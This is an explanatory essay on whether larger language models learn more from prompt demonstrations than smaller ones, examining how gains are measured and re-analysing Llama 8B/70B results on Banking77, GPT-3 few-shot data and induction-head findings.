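# Do larger language models learn more from examples in the prompt than smaller ones?

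## Learning from examples in a prompt, and four ways to measure who gains more

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and a model's size usually means its number of parameters. Meta's Llama 8B has about 8 billion parameters, and Llama 70B has about 70 billion. The parameters normally don't change after training, but a user can still teach the model something by putting worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives.

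Learning from examples in a prompt is called in-context learning. In the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2025) use "prompt" for the entire input to a model, and describe in-context learning as showing the model, inside the prompt, how to solve a problem. Each worked example, an input together with its correct output, is a demonstration. In-context learning has taken place if the model does the task better because of the demonstrations, with its parameters unchanged. Larger models do better on most tasks, so one might expect them to gain more from the same demonstrations too. This is hard to settle, partly because "gaining more" can mean several things.

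A short prompt makes the terms concrete. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) includes one with three demonstrations, all of them messages to a bank's customer service with a label for what the customer wants:

| Customer's message | Label |
|---|---|
| How long will my payment be pending? | pending card payment |
| My physical card is not working | card not working |
| i cant seem to activate card | activate my card |
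| I didn't set up a direct debit payment on my account. | (blank) |

The model has to fill in the blank, but none of the three labels above it fits. These demonstrations therefore convey little beyond the format, which is a short phrase that names the customer's problem. The messages come from Banking77, which *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced. It has 13,083 messages and 77 labels, so a prompt needs 77 demonstrations to show every label once. Some of the labels partly overlap.

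The shot count is the number of demonstrations in a prompt. For a task with labels, it helps to distinguish the total, N, from the number per label, n. Banking77 has 77 labels, so n = 5 means N = 385. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) call prompting many-shot when N is in the hundreds or thousands. Prompts this long became possible only as the context window, the longest input a model accepts, grew from a few thousand tokens in GPT-3 and Llama 2 to a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A Banking77 prompt with 70 demonstrations per label, 5,390 in all, fills the 128,000-token window of the two Llama models that Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*.

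Models of the same size can also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it carries out requests.

### The learning curve

Plotting accuracy against the number of demonstrations in the prompt gives a learning curve. It has a starting point (accuracy with few or no demonstrations), a rise, and a level where it flattens out. Two models can differ in any of these without differing in the others.

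Upasani and colleagues measured such curves for Llama 70B on a range of tasks. On FDA, a test of extracting information from documents, accuracy rose from 39.65% at the baseline to 86.8% with four demonstrations, then only to 89.4% with 16 and 89.7% with 32. Nearly all of the learning came from the first four. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the curve is almost flat. Accuracy rose from 47.99% at the baseline to 51.9% with four demonstrations, then fell to 48.8% with 32.

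A low starting score can reflect an unclear prompt as easily as a weak model. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the same model's score rose from 38.82% to 93.72% with four demonstrations. Four questions can't teach that much science, so the model must have had the knowledge already, and the demonstrations specified what to do with it. Upasani and colleagues interpret the result the same way. Any measure of learning that uses the starting score as its baseline is therefore affected by how clear the original prompt was.

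### Four measures that disagree

Write a(k) for a model's accuracy with k demonstrations, and c for the highest accuracy the task allows. Four quantities then compete for the title of "gaining more":

- accuracy at a given shot count, a(k);
- points gained over a baseline, a(k) − a(0);
- the share of remaining errors removed, (a(k) − a(0)) / (c − a(0));
- the demonstrations needed to reach a set accuracy r, that is, the smallest k for which a(k) is at least r.

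Suppose 100 demonstrations raise a large model's score from 70% to 85% and a small model's from 50% to 75%, and that a perfect score is possible, so c = 100%.

| Measure | Large model | Small model | Gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 100 demonstrations | 85% | 75% | large |
| Points gained | 15 | 25 | small |
| Share of errors removed | 15 of 30, half | 25 of 50, half | neither |
| Demonstrations needed for 75% | fewer than 100 | 100 | large |

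All four rows describe the same two curves. The top row is useful for choosing a model to deploy, but it is a poor guide to learning because the large model reaches most of its 85% without any demonstrations.

Points gained subtracts that head start but favors whoever starts lower. Education researchers have argued over this for decades, and many instead use the share of errors removed, which they call "normalized gain". *Normal gains* (Navarrete-Ulloa, Giaconi and Contador, 2026) explains the bias with a simple model in which a student learns some fraction F of what they did not yet know. If two students have the same F, the one with the lower starting score gains more points. Dividing the points each student gained by the points they could have gained gives F.

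Other researchers have found that normalized gains still correlate with starting scores. Navarrete-Ulloa and colleagues prove that measurement error alone can produce such a correlation, so that learners with low starting scores appear to learn at a higher rate even if they do not. For language models, the problem is worst near the top of the scale. If a model goes from 95% to 96%, it has removed a fifth of its errors, but one point of noise could raise the second score to 97% and double the normalized gain to two fifths.

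Counting the demonstrations a model needs to reach a given error avoids dividing by small remainders. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on artificial curve-fitting tasks for which the best possible predictor is known. For each error target, they divided the number of demonstrations the transformers needed by the number that predictor needed. The ratio was at most 1.1 for undemanding targets and rose to about 1.45 for the most demanding. The transformers' error kept falling, so an ordinary plot of error against the number of demonstrations would not have made this growing inefficiency obvious.

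The count has weaknesses too. It is undefined for a learner that never reaches the target. On demanding targets, Joo and Klabjan's transformers still fell short in roughly a fifth of cases when given three times as many demonstrations as the best of several standard statistical methods needed. Like plain accuracy, the count also fully credits a head start. In the example above, the large model reaches 70% with no demonstrations, so none of that accuracy comes from learning from them.

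More fundamentally, the measures disagree because there are several legitimate ways to state how often a model is wrong. The same four accuracies can also be expressed as the number of questions per error. The large model goes from one error in every 3.3 questions to one in 6.7, an increase of 3.3 questions, while the small model goes from one in 2 to one in 4, an increase of 2. The large model therefore gains more in questions per error, although the small model gains more in percentage points and the two tie on the share of errors removed.

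Psychologists know this trap well, or ought to. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a 100-kilometre drive: speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves about 14, although both are increases of 10 km/h. A difference between two gains can vanish under a change of scale as long as the two lines do not cross. If they do cross, no change of scale that preserves the order of the scores can undo it. A small model that ends up above a large one after starting below it is therefore much firmer evidence than a small model that merely gained more points. (The crossing still has to be larger than the noise.)

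Accuracy is still a meaningful number. It is a relative frequency, and Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, class relative frequencies among the quantities with the most firmly fixed scale. The claim "the small model gained 25 points of accuracy" is therefore clear. Treating that gain as a measure of how much the model learned is a problem, because nobody has shown that ten points of accuracy represent the same amount of learning at 50% as at 80%.

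### How a ceiling closes a gap

A perfect score is impossible on many tasks because some test questions are mislabeled and others have no single right answer. The highest accuracy possible on a task is its ceiling. Suppose a task has a ceiling of 90% and two models learn it at the same rate, with every 100 demonstrations halving the gap between a model's accuracy and the ceiling.

| Demonstrations | Large model | Small model | Gap in points |
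|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| 100 | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| 200 | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| 300 | 87.5% | 85% | 2.5 |
| 400 | 88.75% | 87.5% | 1.25 |

From 70% accuracy onwards, the small model's curve is the large model's curve shifted right by 100 demonstrations. The gap between them narrows on a plot because the large model is nearing the ceiling, while the small model's learning never improves relative to the large model's. An analyst who overlooks the ceiling and takes 100% as the maximum would even conclude that the small model is the better learner, because after 400 demonstrations it would appear to have removed 75% of its errors and the large model 62.5%.

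The same pattern has misled researchers in experiments on people. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* surveys studies of whether people are more likely to miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession when the first is harder. The accuracy curves converged close to 100% in every experiment that found such an effect, and ran roughly parallel in the experiments that found none.

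Accuracy on Banking77 very probably has a ceiling below 100%. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, flagged more than 1,400 of its 10,003 training messages (14%) as possibly mislabelled. For example, one customer's question about how long a card will take to arrive is labelled "card arrival", while another customer's nearly identical question is labelled "card delivery estimate". When Ying and Thomas removed the flagged messages, a simple classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. The filtering method itself accounts for part of that rise, since one of their two filters looked for messages whose labels a similar classifier rated as unlikely. The flagged messages are only suspected errors, so subtracting 14% from 100% would not give the ceiling.

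Rechecking labels by hand gives a better estimate of the ceiling. *TamilEOT (2026)* introduces a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished. It estimates a ceiling of 97.1% from 197 clips that one listener rechecked. Its best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points below that ceiling.

A ceiling also doesn't affect all models equally. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets are wrong. On the mislabelled images they examined, higher-capacity models agreed with the wrong labels more often than lower-capacity models did, and they did worse when scored against labels corrected by people. These models were image classifiers trained in the ordinary way. If large language models pick up systematic labelling mistakes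 from examples in a prompt in the same way, their measured accuracy could be higher than their correct answers alone would justify, and a comparison by size would make them look better than they are.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experimenter can attribute a difference between two learning curves to model size only if nearly everything else is the same, starting with the model family and its training. Agarwal and colleagues tested two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro on planning package deliveries. The older version improved quickly up to about ten demonstrations and then stalled, while the newer one started higher and climbed from 42% to 62%. An update to one model changed the shape of its curve, so a comparison across families can hardly isolate the effect of size.

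Both models should also receive the same demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues built each longer prompt to include everything in the shorter ones, so that a higher shot count added information, and they averaged over several random selections. The order of the demonstrations also matters. When Upasani and colleagues shuffled them ten times, the accuracy of Llama 8B varied by 2–3%. The gap of 1.25 points in the last row of the table above is smaller than that variation.

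The template (the wording and layout around the demonstrations), the test questions and the scoring also have to stay fixed. Suppose a scorer accepts only the exact label. A model that writes "broken card" for "card not working" gets no credit, although it understood the message. Once a demonstration shows it the official label, its accuracy rises, even though it already understood the task's messages. If small models make this mistake more often, exact scoring will make them look like faster learners.

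Even with all of that controlled, the number of parameters is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. It doesn't reflect how much text the model was trained on or what happened after that training. In figures that Xiao and Zhu collected, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while Gemma 7B has a twenty-fifth of the parameters and trained on 6 trillion tokens, twenty times as many. With 50 demonstrations per label on Banking77, the base version of Llama 8B reached 33.9% and the instruction-tuned version, which has the same number of parameters, reached 80.8%. That 47-point difference is larger than most experiments find between a small model and a large one.

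## Llama 8B and 70B on a 77-way classification task

In March 2026, Upasani and colleagues from the AI hardware company SambaNova Systems and Stanford University reported that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had caught up with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size. They tested both on Banking77, which has 77 labels for bank customers' messages. The smaller model trailed for most of the experiment, but with the longest prompt, the larger one lost more than eight points and finished slightly behind.

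Each prompt contained N demonstrations and an instruction, followed by a new message to classify. In the size comparison, the number per label, n, is only an average, because Upasani and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the whole dataset without balancing the labels. If all labels were equally common, a prompt with N = 77 would lack demonstrations for about 28 of the 77 labels, while a prompt with N = 385 would lack them for hardly any. The largest prompt filled the context window with 5,390 demonstrations of about 24 tokens each, or 54% of Banking77's training messages.

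### The lead widened before it vanished

The paper shows the comparison only as a plot. *Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the company's website, gives the underlying numbers.

| N | n | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Lead of 70B in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 43.0% | 57.0% | 14.0 |
| 77 | 1 | 68.9% | 69.8% | 0.9 |
| 154 | 2 | 73.3% | 79.5% | 6.2 |
| 231 | 3 | 74.8% | 80.3% | 5.5 |
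| 308 | 4 | 76.6% | 82.4% | 5.8 |
| 385 | 5 | 78.2% | 85.2% | 7.0 |
| 3,850 | 50 | 80.8% | 88.6% | 7.8 |
| 5,390 | 70 | 82.3% | 80.3% | −2.0 |

In the table, the 70B's lead over the 8B grew from 0.9 points at 77 demonstrations to 7.8 at 3,850. In the next step, the 70B fell 8.3 points and the 8B rose 1.5, a swing of 9.8 points in the 8B's favor. These results don't match Upasani and colleagues' description of a gap that narrows at high shot counts until "the 8B model catches up".

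The 8B model nearly caught up with the 70B over the first 77 demonstrations, which raised its accuracy by 25.9 points and the 70B's by 12.8. From there to 3,850 demonstrations, the 70B gained 18.8 points and the 8B 11.9. Which model gains more therefore depends on the number of demonstrations and on the measure. Over the whole range, the 8B gained more points (37.8 against 31.6), but the 70B was more accurate and reached 80% with 231 demonstrations, while the 8B was still at 78.2% with 385.

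The early catch-up may have come mainly from learning what form the answer should take, rather than which messages belong to which label. The 8B may have needed more help with the form. With 77 random demonstrations, only about 49 of the 77 labels appear. A model that correctly classified all the messages belonging to those labels, and no others, would score about 63% on a test that covers the labels evenly. Both models did better, so they must have produced some correct labels that no demonstration had shown, either because the instruction lists the labels or because the models guessed their wording.

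Upasani and colleagues also report that the 8B's accuracy plateaus at around 50 to 70 demonstrations per label, but their measurements are too sparse to locate a plateau. They tested nothing between 5 and 50 demonstrations per label, and nothing above 70 because the context window was full. Accuracy rose by about 0.75 points per thousand extra demonstrations between 385 and 3,850 in total, and by about 1.0 between 3,850 and 5,390. The curve had clearly become much flatter than at the start, but the last two scores don't show that accuracy had stopped rising.

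### How much of this could be chance

A different set of demonstrations would have produced somewhat different scores. Upasani and colleagues ran each 8B setting ten times, and the standard deviation across runs was between 1.4 and 2.9 points. They attribute this variation to the order of the demonstrations, but they also report that the demonstrations themselves differed between runs. The choice of demonstrations may well matter more than their order. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of up to 128 demonstrations and found little variation on classification tasks. The published table doesn't give the spread for the 70B.

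The choice of test messages adds further error. Upasani and colleagues took their version of the task from *LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on 500 messages spread evenly over the labels. Their scores are consistent with a test of that size, because accuracy on 500 messages can only move in steps of 0.2 percentage points, and all 14 scores they list for prompts built from similar demonstrations are multiples of 0.2.

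The standard error of an accuracy p on 500 messages is √(p(1 − p)/500), or 1.4 to 2.1 points for the scores below. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. As a rule of thumb, a difference smaller than two standard errors could easily be chance.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
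| 70B ahead of 8B, N = 77 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 70B ahead of 8B, N = 3,850 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Rise of 8B from N = 3,850 to 5,390 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Fall of 70B from N = 3,850 to 5,390 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 8B ahead of 70B, N = 5,390 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The small model's final lead is ten messages out of 500. The calculation treats the two scores as independent, which probably overstates the error, since both models classified the same messages. But even if the models were both right or both wrong on 90% of them, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the lead could still be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the two curves really cross.

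The 70B model's fall is much harder to dismiss as noise. It is 3.6 standard errors if only the choice of test messages matters. It is about 2 if the 70B's scores also varied between sets of demonstrations as much as the 8B's did, and each score came from a single run. The second estimate is pessimistic because the 80.3% score is presumably an average over several runs, since 80.3% of 500 messages would be 401.5 correct answers.

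### A ceiling does not explain it

The gap between the two models widened as the 70B model approached its best score, then closed because that model's score fell. A ceiling effect would instead have closed the gap by flattening both models' curves just below the maximum score.

Both models also finished well below the best published accuracy on Banking77, which Li and colleagues list as 94.4%. RoBERTa, an older and far smaller language model, reached that score after further training on labelled messages. The Llama models' final scores of 82.3% and 80.3% are 12 and 14 points lower. Both were capable of more, since the 70B had reached 88.6% with fewer demonstrations and the 8B scored 90.2% when it received well-chosen ones.

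Ying and Thomas flagged 14% of the training labels in Banking77 as possible errors. If the same share of test labels were wrong at random, no classifier could score much above 86%, but the result here is 94.4%. One reason for the discrepancy may be that many of the flags are false alarms. One of their two filters flagged 965 messages and the other 590, but only 127 messages were flagged by both, and the filters suggested the same correction for just 80 of those.

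Another possible reason is that labelling mistakes follow patterns. "Can you tell me when my money transfer will go through" is labelled "pending transfer", while a customer who asks how long to wait before a transfer arrives gets "transfer timing". With enough examples, a classifier could learn these annotators' habits even if there is no good reason for them, and so score higher than the share of labels that are correct. Some of the remaining errors are the classifier's own mistakes. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (2024) describes three requests for a spare card that a trained classifier mistook for questions about the charge for topping up by card, because they contained the word "card".

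The demonstrations also contain suspect labels. A random selection of 5,390 would include about 770 of them, and a selection of 3,850, the size at which the 70B scored best, would include about 550. The proportion is the same, so a worse mix of labels can't explain the 70B's drop in score.

### "Over-conditioning" and what would test it

Upasani and colleagues call the 70B's fall "consistent with over-conditioning" and write that the 8B "remains in a signal-accumulation regime". In their follow-up, they explain over-conditioning as larger models being too sensitive to what is in the prompt when there are very many demonstrations. On this view, the small model takes less from each demonstration, so more of them still help it when they have already begun to mislead the large model.

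Upasani and colleagues also propose an explanation for the plateau based on attention, the operation with which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. For each token it processes, the model gives every earlier token a weight, then takes a weighted average of the information stored for those tokens. The weights add up to one, so thousands of demonstrations must share a fixed total. Once the prompt contains enough demonstrations to identify the task, further ones mostly repeat the same information and change the average very little. They suggest that in very long prompts, dividing the weight among so many demonstrations may even reduce accuracy.

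This is a reasonable account of diminishing returns, but it applies to both models and doesn't explain why the larger one's performance should fall first. Over-conditioning is supposed to explain that, but no experiment in the paper isolates it, so the term so far only describes the fall.

Testing these explanations would require examining the 70B's mistakes. If the model relies too heavily on the prompt, it should too often predict labels that are frequent among the demonstrations or appear near the end of them. If its attention is spread across too much of the prompt, it should more often confuse similar labels such as "pending transfer" and "transfer timing". Upasani and colleagues publish only overall accuracy and leave accuracy by label to future work.

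Some of the mistakes may be replies that don't name a label. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for long prompts, reproduces a Claude model's answers to Banking77 messages. Given a question about a blocked PIN, the model began to list steps for unblocking it. The scorer counts this as an error, although it doesn't show whether the model could tell the labels apart. A few dozen such answers would be enough to produce the 70B's entire fall.

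### The small model falls too

The strongest evidence against an explanation by size comes from the same paper. Upasani and colleagues also tested other ways to choose demonstrations for the 8B. For one of them, they used a separate model to convert every message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and then built a new prompt for each test message from the training messages closest to it. They also tried balanced versions of both methods, with exactly n demonstrations for every label. Upasani and colleagues report these accuracies for the 8B:

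| n | Random | Most similar | Random, balanced | Most similar, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 90.2% | 57.3% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 73.3% | 85.2% | 57.2% | 81.2% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 84.2% | 37.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 85.6% | 40.6% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 78.2% | 81.0% | 30.2% | 77.4% |
| 50 | 80.8% | 67.8% | 48.7% | 73.2% |
| 70 | 82.3% | 53.4% | 45.2% | 67.4% |

With the 77 most similar demonstrations, in a prompt of roughly 2,000 tokens, the 8B scored 90.2%. The 70B's best score in the size comparison was no higher, and it came from a prompt fifty times as long. Chung and colleagues also found that similar demonstrations beat dissimilar ones on Banking77, averaging over five models and using at most 128 demonstrations. Choosing the right 77 examples improves a classifier's accuracy more than using a model with nine times as many parameters.

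The 8B model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 53.4% as Upasani and colleagues increased the number of nearest messages in the prompt from 77 to 5,390. The 5,390 most similar messages include the 77 most similar, so the added messages alone caused the 37-point loss. A model that is "less sensitive" to overlong prompts should not lose this much accuracy when messages are added.

Upasani and colleagues attribute the collapse to redundancy, since a prompt full of similar messages is less diverse than a random selection. That is plausible for short prompts but hard to believe with 5,390 demonstrations. At that size, the "most similar" messages make up about half of the dataset, and a random selection would share more than half of its messages with them. Yet the random prompts scored 29 points higher. The order of the demonstrations seems a likelier cause. If the prompt lists them from most to least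 similar, for example, the useful ones end up more than 100,000 tokens away from the message to be classified.

Order could also explain the odd results for balanced random prompts. At n = 5 they scored 30.2%, against 78.2% for unbalanced ones, and guaranteeing every label five demonstrations seems unlikely to lower the score by 48 points. Upasani and colleagues refer at one point to "label-clustered prompting", which suggests that they placed all demonstrations of a label next to each other. Li and colleagues tested such grouping on TacRED, a task with 41 labels for relations between people, places and organizations. Performance dropped by 20.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and by 22.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With grouped demonstrations, some smaller models could handle only the labels at the end of the prompt.

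### Model version, training and the edge of the window

The two Llama models differ in more than size, since the 70B comes from a later release (3.3) than the 8B (3.1). Yen and colleagues tested both versions of the 70B on five classification tasks, including Banking77, with numbers in place of the original labels. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the 8B averaged 83.9%, Llama-3.1-70B 81.4% and Llama-3.3-70B 77.8%. The 70B's score thus fell 3.6 points between releases, more than the 2.5 points separating the 8B from the 70B of the same release.

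Upasani and colleagues ran the base version of only the 8B model, so their comparison of the two sizes doesn't rule out effects from differences in instruction tuning. The base 8B performed near chance with one to five demonstrations per label. Increasing the number per label from 50 to 70 raised its accuracy only from 33.9% to 35.9%, less than half of what the instruction-tuned 8B reached. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning greatly improves a model's ability to use demonstrations.

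An older result makes that doubtful. Li and colleagues gave 385 Banking77 demonstrations to a range of base models with around 7 billion parameters. A version of Llama 2 scored 77.2%, Qwen 1.5 67.8% and Mistral 64.0%, while several others scored zero or close to it. So a base model of this size can learn the task from 385 demonstrations, yet the newer base Llama 8B got only a third of the answers right with ten times as many. Scores that vary this much between similar models suggest a mismatch between the model and the prompt. For instance, Upasani and colleagues put their instruction after the demonstrations, where a base model may not treat it as a request.

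The fall also occurs at the last measurement, where the prompt fills the window completely. The previous prompt had 3,850 demonstrations and took up about 91,000 tokens. Both the number of demonstrations and the length of the prompt then increased, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 70B had too many demonstrations or just too much text. Padding the shorter prompt to 128,000 tokens with irrelevant text would separate these explanations. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024), Llama-3.1-70B lost its lead over the 8B in the same region, while the equally large Qwen2-72B held steady. This suggests that the cause is how Meta trained its models on long texts rather than their size.

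### One dataset

Upasani and colleagues tested the 70B, but not the 8B, on eight other tasks, with at most 32 demonstrations. On SWDE, which tests extracting facts from web pages, the score rose from 74.2% to 96.4%, with most of the gain coming from the first four demonstrations. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.7% with four demonstrations and then levelled off. Translation between English and German improved by two to three points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. On DROP, which asks questions about a text that require counting or arithmetic, the score started very low, at 10.8, and was still rising when it reached 15.8 at 32 demonstrations.

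A separate experiment tested demonstrations with written-out reasoning on 198 difficult science questions from GPQA. The 70B model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 60.9% with one demonstration and 61.1% with four, then fell to 57.3% with 32. Upasani and colleagues interpret the decline as another case of attention spread too thin. However, the decline is less than 4 points, and the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 5 points with 198 questions, so it could be due to chance.

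These prompts were all much shorter than the length at which the 70B model failed on Banking77; the 32 reasoning demonstrations took up 14,700 tokens. The comparison by size uses only Banking77, so Upasani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

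## Early evidence from GPT-3 and from prediction error along the context

The idea that larger models get more out of demonstrations predates the Llama experiment and comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight base models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and concluded that "larger models make increasingly efficient use of in-context information". Two years later, researchers at the AI company Anthropic measured in-context learning differently and found almost the same amount in models of very different sizes.

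The GPT-3 models are unusually well suited to a comparison by size because all eight were trained on 300 billion tokens and have a context window of 2,048 tokens. This window typically holds 10 to 100 demonstrations, so these experiments don't cover many-shot prompting, which uses more.

### Removing symbols from words

Brown and colleagues based their claim about efficiency on an invented task. They put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, and the model had to recover the word, so that "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" became "succession". They chose tasks like this because the training text was unlikely to contain them. Their plot shows steeper learning curves for larger models, with or without an instruction in the prompt. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the accuracy at three points:

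| Parameters | No demonstrations | 1 demonstration | 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.0% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| 13 billion | 0.9% | 6.6% | 27.3% |
| 175 billion | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |

Here all four measures of "gaining more" agree. The largest model ends up most accurate and gains the most points, 59 compared with 26 and 4 for two smaller models. It also removes the largest share of its errors (64%, compared with 27% and 4%), and with one demonstration it scores higher than the 13B model does with 100.

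Higher starting accuracy doesn't explain the 175B model's larger gain. The 13B model with one demonstration (6.6%) is about as accurate as the 175B model with none (8.3%). Another 99 demonstrations raised the 13B model's accuracy to 27.3%, while a single one raised the 175B model's to 45.4%. The comparison somewhat favors the 175B model, because its gain includes the first demonstration, which helps more than any later one. The instruction asks the model to "unscramble the letters into a word" and doesn't mention symbols, so only a demonstration shows what the task is.

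Most of the difference between these two models comes from that first demonstration, which raised the 175B model's accuracy by 37 points and the 13B model's by 6. The next 99 demonstrations produced similar gains, 22 points for the 175B model and 21 for the 13B, although the 175B model removed a larger share of its remaining errors.

It is also unclear how much of the small models' failure comes from not learning from the demonstrations. GPT-3 reads text in tokens that often span several letters, so it has to break them apart to solve this task. A model could work out the task from the demonstrations and still be unable to break the tokens apart.

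Scoring whole words exaggerates the contrast further. Suppose that every word had eight letters and that a model's chances of getting each one right were independent. The 13B's rise from 0.9% to 27.3% of words would then correspond to a rise from 55% to 85% of letters, and the 175B's rise from 8.3% to 67.2% of words to a rise from 73% to 95% of letters, so the smaller model would have gained more percentage points. Real spelling mistakes aren't independent, but the example shows how much the shape of these curves depends on whether words or letters are scored.

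Brown and colleagues call the symbol results "particularly striking". The three models' scores were more evenly spread on another word task, which moved letters from one end of a word to the other ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"). With 100 demonstrations, they scored 14.5%, 27.7% and 37.9%. When words were spelled backwards, no model reached 0.5%, including the 175-billion-parameter model with 100 demonstrations.

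### Averages across benchmarks

Brown and colleagues also plotted average accuracy over 42 benchmarks and found that it rose faster with model size when the prompt contained demonstrations. They warn that the average isn't a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". The average mixes very different tasks, and the number of demonstrations in the longest prompts ranges from 7 to 100.

Their appendix lists 41 accuracy scores for every model, of which 15 are for arithmetic and word puzzles and 26 for other tasks, mostly existing language tests. Averaging them shows where the effect of size is concentrated:

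| Parameters | No demonstrations | 1 demonstration | Several | Total gain in points | Gain on arithmetic and word puzzles | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 28.9% | 31.5% | 33.1% | 4.2 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 13 billion | 33.9% | 40.2% | 43.1% | 9.2 | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| 175 billion | 42.4% | 50.9% | 57.2% | 14.8 | 24.8 | 9.0 |

The larger models gained more points even though they started higher. Size made a much bigger difference on the puzzles, where the 175B model gained over eight times as many points as the 1.3B model, compared with less than twice as many on the other tasks.

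Some of the gain on those other tasks has little to do with learning the task. In WiC, the model must say whether a word is used in the same way in two sentences, so guessing would score about 50%. Without demonstrations, all eight models scored exactly 0%, presumably because they didn't answer in the required form. One demonstration raised all eight to between 48.6% and 50.3%, so they had apparently learned the form of the answer but nothing about how to choose the right one. Gains of this kind are about equal for all sizes, so they make the larger models' advantage look proportionally smaller than it is.

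The most informative tasks are those on which two models score about the same without demonstrations. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, the 13B model scored 52.7% without demonstrations and the 175B model 53.7%. With 20 demonstrations, the 13B model gained 0.8 points and the 175B model gained 11.5, leaving their final scores more than three standard errors apart. The two models also start within about a point of each other on RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another. There, the 13B model lost 2.2 points with demonstrations and the 175B model gained 9.4. On WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the 13B model gained slightly more (10.6 points against 9.6). So the larger model doesn't always gain more, but its advantage on the other two tasks is hard to explain by starting scores or by a small model's inability to spell.

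### Prediction error at the 50th and 500th token

The results of few-shot tests like these depend on which tasks the experimenter picks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) avoided this choice in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by measuring how well models predict ordinary text. A model predicts later tokens in a document better than early ones because it has more preceding text to go on, and they counted that improvement as in-context learning.

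Their measure of error is the loss. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, in units called nats. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Writing L(i) for the average loss on the i-th token over many texts, they define

in-context learning score = L(500) − L(50).

The score is negative when predictions improve, though Olsson and colleagues often leave off the minus sign. They chose the 50th and 500th tokens somewhat arbitrarily. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify a text's language and document type, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token passage.

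After training, the loss at the 500th token was about 0.4 nats lower than at the 50th. This means the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged geometrically, was about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as high at the later position. Olsson and colleagues were surprised that this drop in loss hardly depended on the model. It was about the same for a model with two layers (a layer is one round of processing) as for one with 13 billion parameters. The drop rose suddenly from below 0.15 nats early in training, then stayed the same as training went on.

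They describe the score as "seemingly constant" and checked whether their definition caused this. They measured the fall in loss from various positions to the end of an 8,192-token context and again found only small differences between models. For some starting positions, the smaller models improved slightly more.

Large models were still better at predicting every token, but Olsson and colleagues found that they gained all of their advantage very early in the context, most of it within the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes improved by roughly the same amount. Small models narrowed the gap slightly around the 100th token, which Olsson and colleagues interpret as picking up easy information that the large models had already used. Part of the early advantage may come from large models having stored more facts about the world, which lets them identify a document's topic from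 less text.

Models with the same score don't necessarily learn the same amount from context, either. A fall of 0.4 nats raises a probability from 10% to about 15%, or from 20% to about 30%, so the better model gains twice as many percentage points for the same score. Olsson and colleagues make the related suggestion that the same improvement is harder to achieve from a lower loss, which makes the constancy of the score "strange" rather than "shocking".

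### What the score may mostly measure

A likely reason for the constancy is that much of the improvement comes from copying, which even a small model can do. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, separate units that each draw information from selected earlier tokens. Olsson and colleagues studied a type they call induction heads. When a token A appears again in a text, an induction head finds the token B that followed it before and makes B more likely. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, such heads help predict "Dursley" once the name has appeared.

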